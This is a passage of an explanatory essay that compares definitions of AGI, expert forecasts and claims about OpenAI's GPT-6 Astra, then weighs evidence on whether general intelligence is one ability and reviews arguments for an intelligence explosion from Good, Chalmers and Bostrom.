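The total depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage counted for half the score and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a model with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be severely impaired, and advise reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes calculating the total so that a severe weakness in one ability drags down the whole score, just as such a weakness tends to affect the rest of a person's life.

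A perfect score is a high standard for a "well-educated adult" because few graduates have mastered every ability on the list. The tests are also in English and reflect one culture. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with naming its comparison group precisely, but notes that it doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it does well only when prompted. OpenAI's charter is stricter on this point because it explicitly requires autonomy.

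### How the definition moves the forecast

The most demanding of these definitions comes from a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, together with superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

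- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century, so combining the two expert medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The forecasts are also for when the experts will agree, which could be some time after the system appears.

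The same panel gave much earlier dates for a less demanding milestone. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can finish, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The median expert gave even odds that an AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028. The panel's forecasts for the two milestones are about twenty years apart, so there could be a long period in which AI can do a full day's programming but does not meet the institute's definition of AGI.

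If a system in 2028 did the computer work of 80% of office occupations as well as the median employee, but at ten times the cost, Morris and colleagues might well call it Competent AGI. It would not meet the institute's definition, because it would cover too few jobs, perform them too poorly and cost too much. A forecaster who was certain that such a system was coming could therefore still answer "2050" to the survey.

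Forecasts also depend on whether the definition of AGI includes physical ability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains that the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics in its definition. This could make it harder to satisfy than a definition limited to remote work. But the Metaculus definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight, so an AI might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In a 2022 survey that used this definition, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The 2026 survey used a different definition, and many forecasters shortened their timelines after ChatGPT, so either change could account for a difference between the two results.

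The institute's own wording varies. In a footnote, it describes the timeline question as asking when a commercial system will exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person alive is a higher standard than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks is looser than 90% of them in every occupation. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date should quote the two conditions with it.

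### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

OpenAI's latest flagship model shows how little the published evidence settles. Greg Brockman, the company's president, introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the organisation behind the field's main conference and journal, points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Measured against the definitions above, Astra's position is as follows:

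| Definition | Score for Astra | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No agreed test | Not shown |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | No official benchmark | Open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Published scores end with GPT-5 | Depends above all on memory storage |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The panel's vote decides | Nobody has shown superiority in every occupation |

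In the commentary *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI in education, judges Astra against the charter and calls it "proto-AGI". He sees major advances in using a computer, learning quickly and sustaining a line of reasoning, but no proof that Astra is better than people at most economically valuable work. That seems fair, since games and mathematical problems are a small part of what employers pay for.

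Someone would have to run the ability tests on Astra to know how much of the 43% that GPT-5 missed it has made up. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score would be guesswork. Any model that scores zero for memory storage can reach 90% at most. Astra can keep notes during a task, but the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that Astra discards the notation it invents once the task is over and cannot build on it in the next. If so, Astra still lacks much of what Hendrycks and colleagues test under memory storage.

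A system could also equal people at a task and still fail the institute's definition because it costs too much. In its best ARC-AGI-3 run, Astra cost roughly 26 times as much per game as a human tester. Playing games is not an occupation, though, and the ratio could be far lower in ordinary office work.

### The case that AGI is already here

Seven months before Astra's release, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that large language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist.

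Their argument begins with people. They assume that human beings have general intelligence, and they start from a common informal description of it which Tree of Woe, in *Well, That Happened Fast*, a newsletter, quotes: the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". People decide that somebody else is intelligent by watching what that person does, without opening the skull or setting one decisive exam. Chen and colleagues want to treat machines the same way, with evidence that builds up in three stages. Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the commentary, lists them:

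- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that the leading models meet the first two levels, but do not require the third for general intelligence, because few people would meet it either. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, excerpted by Briefly, gives some of the evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, human judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they recognised the actual people. Models have also achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and worked with leading mathematicians to prove theorems.

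*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) expects critics to answer each AI success with a new demand. According to a set of notes on the commentary, it calls this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", because a theory that always predicts failure just beyond the latest achievement can never be proved wrong. This is a good argument against critics who change their criteria after each success. It has less force against Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote down their list of abilities four months before the commentary appeared and found GPT-5 a little over halfway to meeting it.

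The Turing test is the weakest part of the evidence. Morris and colleagues had already rejected it as a standard for AGI because in practice it tends to show how easily people can be fooled. If judges take a model for human more often than they do real people, the model is very good at seeming human, but that doesn't show it can do what people do. The mathematical results are much stronger evidence, but they show high ability in certain fields, and the definition requires breadth.

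The two papers disagree most clearly over memory. Remembering a colleague's name from yesterday is a cognitive task that nearly everyone can do, but GPT-5 scored zero on such tasks. A defender of Chen and colleagues could reply that people with severe amnesia cannot form new memories either, yet are still intelligent. That seems right about intelligence as a mental quality. It also explains why a system that is generally intelligent in this sense could still be a poor replacement for an employee, who has to learn the job over weeks and months. Chen and colleagues can therefore be right about their definition while Astra falls short of OpenAI's.

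Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, doubts that these systems are intelligent at all. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he called them "deeply flawed imitators" in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society. He thinks they exploit the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a program with human abilities because it talks like a person. He also argued that the gains from adding more data and computing power were a temporary pattern that had begun to fade. His own 2022 definition of AGI requires reliability as well as flexibility, so a few "very dumb" mistakes count more heavily against a system than they do in the *Nature* commentary. Marcus also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

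The lecture came before both the commentary and Astra, so it does not directly address either. The warning about the Eliza effect applies well to the Turing-test result, but it cannot account for a correct proof, because a proof's correctness does not depend on the impression the system makes. Marcus's forecast of fading progress looks weaker after Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3, though that gain may not have come from scale alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also said that AGI is still years away, so the company that published the levels and the company that declared an AGI era disagree about the state of the field.

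Some of those who say AGI has arrived use an easy standard. R&D World reports that Huang made the claim earlier in 2026, using a definition that an agent could meet by creating a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like NVIDIA at zero. In the spring, Brockman thought OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. By September he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, though The Hornet, a business newsletter, notes that he conceded the term was a "gray, fuzzy thing".

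### Whether any threshold matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the social effects of AI, think the search for the right definition is a mistake. They argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of capability suddenly brings about the effects on the world. Those effects depend on how fast organisations adopt AI and reorganise their work around it, which takes years or decades. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives a business or a government no guidance on what to do next.

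Some people who worry far more about sudden change also reject the threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI will master different abilities at different times, perhaps calculus before driving, so there will be "no clear finish line". They want governments to watch for expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research. A system could threaten national security while still being unable to fold clothes. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to AGI both as a goal for the field and as a measure of progress.

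OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its largest early backer, support the sceptics. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the two companies had defined AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with a fixed term, and that Brockman now describes AGI as more of a mission or a spirit.

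Defenders of the term accept part of this. Morris and colleagues agree that a single endpoint is unhelpful, so they propose levels, with different risks at each. They still want a shared vocabulary because researchers, forecasters and regulators already use AGI to state goals, predictions and dangers, and will keep doing so even if they mean different things by it. Hendrycks and colleagues think vagueness causes the unproductive debates and that a testable definition would fix this. Hendrycks co-wrote both the paper that found no endpoint and the one that defined one, seven months apart. The two papers are compatible if the score is used to measure progress and the list of dangerous abilities is used to decide when to act.

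Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most open to challenge where AI does AI research. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not hold back a company that used its own systems to build better ones. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that could run all of AI research and development without people. They treat this as a different threshold from AGI, and a system could cross it before or after matching a well-educated adult.

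## Whether general intelligence is one ability or a collection of skills

An AI that became excellent at AI research might or might not also become excellent at medicine, law and running a business, depending on whether broad competence comes from one underlying ability or from many separate skills that developers have to build one by one. Definitions of AGI do not resolve this question, because a test that adds up scores can give the same total in both cases.

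### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved two theorems that people often cite against the idea of an all-purpose ability. The theorems concern programs that search for the best of many options, such as the shortest route through a list of cities. A program can learn an option's score only by checking it, and it uses the scores found so far to choose what to check next. A "problem" is any possible assignment of scores to options. The main theorem is:

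Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

- f is a problem, and Σ adds up the results over all possible problems.
- a₁ and a₂ are any two search programs.
- m is the number of different options the program has checked.
- d is a particular list of scores, and P is the probability that the program finds that list.

Across all possible problems, every program does equally well on average, so a program that does better than others on some problems must do worse on the rest. Even if the aim is to find the highest score, a program that always moves towards lower scores does as well on average as one that always moves towards higher scores. The other theorem extends the result to problems that change during the search.

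If three boxes may each contain a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher always opens box 1 and then box 2. A second searcher opens box 1, then opens box 3 if the first box was empty and box 2 if it wasn't. Both find at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. Choosing the second box based on the first doesn't help because, across all eight arrangements, the contents of one box are unrelated to the contents of the others.

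Now suppose that a prize in any box guarantees a prize in every later box. Only four arrangements remain. A searcher who starts with box 3 finds a prize immediately in three of them, compared with one for a searcher who starts with box 1. Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people face are not all equally likely. But they add that structure in the world helps a program only if its method matches that structure, as starting with box 3 does here.

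The argument about general intelligence therefore depends on whether different real problems share enough structure for one learner to suit many of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that they do. They address a related theorem, which shows that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no problems. Nearly all of those problems are random noise. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be compressed by even 20 bits, whereas real data usually compress well. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also objects to treating all problems as equally likely, because past examples would then be no evidence about new ones, and people couldn't learn from experience either.

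Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks, the type of program behind current AI, are biased towards simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for computer vision found regularities in the data, although the images had no meaningful spatial layout. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, assigned much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could produce, and even untrained versions of such models were biased towards simple sequences.

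This is good evidence that one learning method can work in many fields. It is weaker evidence that one trained system will be good in all of them, because the same method could produce a separate specialist for each field.

### The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this in 1904, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* counts it among the best-established findings in psychology. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, called g, explained the pattern.

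Researchers find g by looking for the one number per person that accounts for the most variation in test scores. If ten tests were unrelated, one number could account for only about a tenth of the variation. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60% in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that different sets of tests yield nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and that g predicts job performance and educational attainment.

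Scores on different tests could rise and fall together even if people have no single general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes one explanation, the sampling theory, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. Another possibility is that skills help each other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A model in which abilities strengthen each other fitted the results better than one with g as the common cause.

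There are other reasons the human pattern may not hold for machines. People share a brain design and grow up learning a broad mixture of things, while a machine's mixture depends on its developers. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, was no guide to whether it could read. Krakauer adds that AI models are not like a random sample of people. Each is meant to improve on earlier ones, many learn from overlapping internet text, and companies train with well-known tests in mind. Any of these could make scores on different tests rise together.

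### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, attacked the idea of general intelligence in a podcast in late 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people only seem general to themselves. For example, people are poor at chess because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play, and computers beat them easily. In an earlier talk in Paris, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

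Demis Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess, because people evolved to hunt and gather yet invented chess, science and the 747.

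The Turing-machine argument is too weak, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory could also run any program. That includes a program that learns by trying every possible rule in turn, which might need longer than the age of the universe to learn anything useful. How much a system can learn in a realistic time matters far more than what it could learn with unlimited time. The point about invention is stronger. Evolution could not have prepared people for aircraft design, which suggests that abilities shaped by a narrow set of needs can extend a long way beyond them.

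LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its time, memory and attention are so limited that it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They reject most definitions of AGI on similar grounds. They consider Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent, because an AI that matches a well-educated adult isn't truly general, and Legg and Hutter's infeasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment.

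The objection to Legg and Hutter leaves out the weights in their formula, which let an agent score well while failing in nearly all of the infinitely many environments. The objection to Hendrycks and colleagues is largely about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, and that aiming to copy people could lead researchers to neglect useful abilities that people lack.

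Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, which is close to Chollet's approach, but they don't want to use human performance as the standard. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Although the paper emphasises specialisation, it does not predict narrow machines, because this goal is broader than most definitions of AGI.

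The practical disagreement is about how to build such a system. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because training time and computing power are limited and learning one task can interfere with another. They doubt that an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry would match AlphaFold at proteins, though they allow that it might if it developed specialised parts internally. Some models already send different inputs to different parts of their network, so a single product could contain many specialists. Drexler takes specialisation further by proposing separate AI services.

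### Do AI models have a general factor?

If skills come as a package, models that do well on one test should do well on others, and they do. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that one component accounts for about half the variation in its collection of test scores. In a separate analysis, it measured how similarly pairs of tests rank the same models, with 1 meaning an identical order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

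Other studies have found an even stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one in 591 models using the methods of human intelligence research, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in 156 models. An earlier study of 29 models, summarised alongside Ilić and Gignac's in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three factors instead.

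| Study | Data | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence tests | Many studies | 40–60% |
| Epoch AI | Tests created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they depend on which tests and models each study includes. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample spanning several years will show a strong general factor whatever the cause. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains some of the pattern, but models released around the same time still tend to be strong or weak across tests.

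Krakauer also uses four tests to look for changes over time. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those released after that, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. The evidence is thin, because the last group contains only four models, and one factor would explain at least a third of the variation among four models even if their scores were random. Some of the tests had also become too easy to separate the best models, which weakens correlations even without specialisation. Krakauer acknowledges that the late change is not statistically confirmed, and his data end in 2025, before the current models.

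Epoch AI describes two possible causes of a general factor in test scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce similar test scores, so a general factor can't be used on its own to tell which explanation is right.

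The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks. GPT-5 improved broadly over GPT-4 on the ability tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, except in long-term memory and speed. But since getting better at reading doesn't teach a model to process sound, its developers must have worked on some of these abilities deliberately.

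Epoch AI sees a little support for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component of its data, though this component is only borderline significant. Models that score highly on it are good at long computer-use tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that strength had not carried over fully to mathematics.

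*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) gives stronger support. It separates model performance into eight skills and finds that model size matters noticeably for only one. For the others, scores depend mainly on how well the training suits the skill. Its sample includes small, older models that developers trained heavily on particular kinds of question, so the result may not apply to today's largest systems.

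A better experiment would test models on an unusual task that no developer had trained for and check whether their scores followed the general factor. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training.

### Uneven ability

Averages also hide failures that would be surprising in a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. It adds that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The consultants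 therefore could not easily tell where to rely on it.

One explanation for uneven abilities is that reinforcement learning suits tasks a computer can score, such as mathematics and programming. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, considers current models strong at code and mathematics and increasingly general in their reasoning, but still unable to learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. His assessment fits this explanation, because a breakthrough is hard to score automatically and its value may take years to become clear.

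*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this explanation. It treats training as a limited resource that developers divide among abilities. If they keep giving most of it to a few, the gains must be uneven, and improving one ability can hold back others unless they share enough structure. The no-free-lunch debate depended on the same condition. Only experiments can show how much structure abilities share.

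*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) instead traces the unevenness to a few missing abilities that many tasks need. One is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A student who gets a bad grade can notice the problem and work harder, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared to lack this ability in a chess endgame task, even though it had feedback and tools. The paper notes that a later model may fix this failure. If the explanation is right, adding one missing ability could improve performance on many tasks at once, so today's uneven performance would not rule out a sudden broad gain later.

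### What this means for AI research

If general intelligence is one ability, a company that built an excellent AI researcher would soon have an excellent lawyer, biologist and negotiator as well, even if it had not set out to build them. If it is a collection of skills, research ability could improve much faster than the rest, as the model by Cunningham and colleagues allows.

Even in a contingent world, the gap might not last. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training models on everything, but expects them to have to pay for each improvement. Automated researchers could reduce that cost by writing practice tasks and scoring programs for other occupations. They would help less where feedback from the physical world is slow.

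AI research is also a mixture of skills. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't easily check whether an idea deserves a month of computing time. If skills develop separately, an AI could become very good at writing and testing code while remaining poor at choosing what to test, and people would still have to make those choices.

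## The argument that better machines would design still better ones

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, believed that a machine better than people at designing machines would certainly set off an intelligence explosion. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many later authors date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument takes only a few lines:

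1. An "ultraintelligent" machine would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people had designed it, it could also design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.

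Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good leaves the repetition in the last step implicit. Good also does not say how large the gains would be. The first three steps show at most that the machine could build something better than itself, perhaps only slightly better. An explosion also needs the premise that each gain makes the next one at least as easy, which Good does not support.

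Good ends the passage by saying that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later authors often leave out this condition, although *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet's 2017 essay against the idea, quotes it.

### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

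1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within a few centuries at most.

Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious, and many believers in an explosion expect it much sooner. Each line also assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

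Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers with foresight could do it faster. The second premise depends on an extendible method, his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning procedure and run it for longer, but ordinary reproduction isn't, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children.

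The third premise is Good's argument in a stricter form. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. If each system can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, then repeating this enough times will reach any level of intelligence. The argument requires the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

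An example shows how much depends on the thesis. Suppose the first system has an intelligence of 100 on some scale. In one case, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. In the other, the gain halves with each generation, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

| Generations after the first | Gain of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
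| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th generation. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. If the gains shrink more slowly, as in 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence has no upper limit, but doubling it takes more than 600 generations.

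The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases can converge on a limit, as the halving gains do. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers wrote that he had already defined each step as an increase of at least δ. This answers the formal point but does not explain why a system should always be able to produce a step that large. Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it.

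The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. For any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. On a logarithmic scale, the steady 10% gains in the table would be small, equal steps. Chalmers therefore limits the argument to measures that fit the ordinary sense of being much more intelligent.

His evidence for the thesis is brief. He thinks a 10% increase in design ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He also compares Alan Turing with an average person, saying that their abilities differed relatively little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

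In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes two criticisms of this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it gives no evidence that large gains would continue for many generations. Second, the example depends on confusing intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer, and the computers he designed could not design anything themselves. Both criticisms seem right. The example shows that talent matters a great deal at the start of a field, while the thesis is about what happens later.

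A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of the argument. Suppose people could train a "superteacher" better than every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limited capacity. A defender of Good has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. One difference is that a designer can change a machine's capacity, but a teacher can't change a pupil's.

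### Defeaters and partial explosions

Chalmers also restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires only some ability G, such as programming, where an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Any other ability that rises with G will then grow too. Whether an explosion in programming ability would matter outside programming depends on how closely other abilities follow G.

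He sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles** prevent the loop from feeding itself. Human intelligence might already be near the highest possible level, people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles** keep the growth narrow, because other important abilities don't rise with the one that grows.
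- **Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters, which stop systems from using an ability they have. Disasters and shortages of energy or money belong here, as do a lack of interest in building better AI and active efforts to prevent it.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. He doubts that people are near the highest possible level of intelligence, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently arrived there. He thinks motivational obstacles are the most likely to stop an explosion, because people, or the AI systems themselves, might choose not to build a successor. When he asked staff and cadets at the US military academy at West Point whether the government might try to prevent advanced AI, they thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

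If the proportionality thesis failed, Chalmers would argue instead from the speed and number of machines. A system no more intelligent than a person, but fast enough to do in a second what the Manhattan Project did in five years, would still be far more capable than anyone alive. This reply requires a great deal of fast hardware but no further gains in intelligence.

### Bostrom's rate of improvement

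Chalmers's steps show how far the process might go but not how long it would take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the timing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad gives his formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines apply to improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level.

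Suppose the system does the design work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement, stays constant, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. Bostrom's stronger model also assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Doubling intelligence then doubles the effort and halves the recalcitrance, so progress becomes four times as fast. In his example, people contribute a constant effort, and the system starts out contributing as much as they do. Its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

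Bostrom had five reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the time AI matches people. Thorstad answers each of them:

| Bostrom's reason | Thorstad's answer |
|---|---|
| If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, engineers could quickly simplify it or simulate other people's brains. | Early improvements are often easy, and Bostrom himself accepts that returns could soon diminish. |
| The system could absorb much more knowledge, such as the contents of the Library of Congress. | Humanity already has that knowledge, and it has only taken people so far. |
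| Developers could run it on more or faster hardware. | Fifty years of enormous hardware growth did not produce comparable growth in intelligence. |
| A single software insight might be all that is missing. | This is possible, but Bostrom gives no evidence for it. |
| Once the system's own general reasoning drove its progress, it could turn that reasoning on itself. | This restates the hope behind the hypothesis. |

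Some of these points are now weaker and others stronger. Developers have already trained language models on enormous amounts of text, so AI has used up much of the benefit of extra reading before reaching the level at which Bostrom thought it would help. The last reason has some evidence behind it now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. This shows that AI contributes to its own improvement, but further improvement could still be getting harder.

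To support his claim of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom cited Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He asked readers to suppose that, before AI could help, a roughly constant effort doubled the system's capability every 18 months. Exponential progress from constant effort does imply falling recalcitrance, but Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. According to economists he cites, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a blog post, makes a similar objection. It argues that costs in many industries have fallen as production increased ever faster, so growing effort may explain what looks like falling recalcitrance.

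Thorstad concludes that hardware improvements have become more recalcitrant, but his figures support this only if recalcitrance means the effort needed for each doubling of capacity. Bostrom defines it as the effort needed for each additional unit. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times, while effort rose 18 times, so the effort needed to add one unit fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If capacity itself could do the research, its growth would have supplied far more than the extra effort required.

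Thorstad's stronger point is that hardware capacity isn't intelligence. The computing power used for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration has grown exponentially, but performance on the usual measures has improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves like those measures, each unit of intelligence became harder to add, and Bostrom's model doesn't produce even exponential growth.

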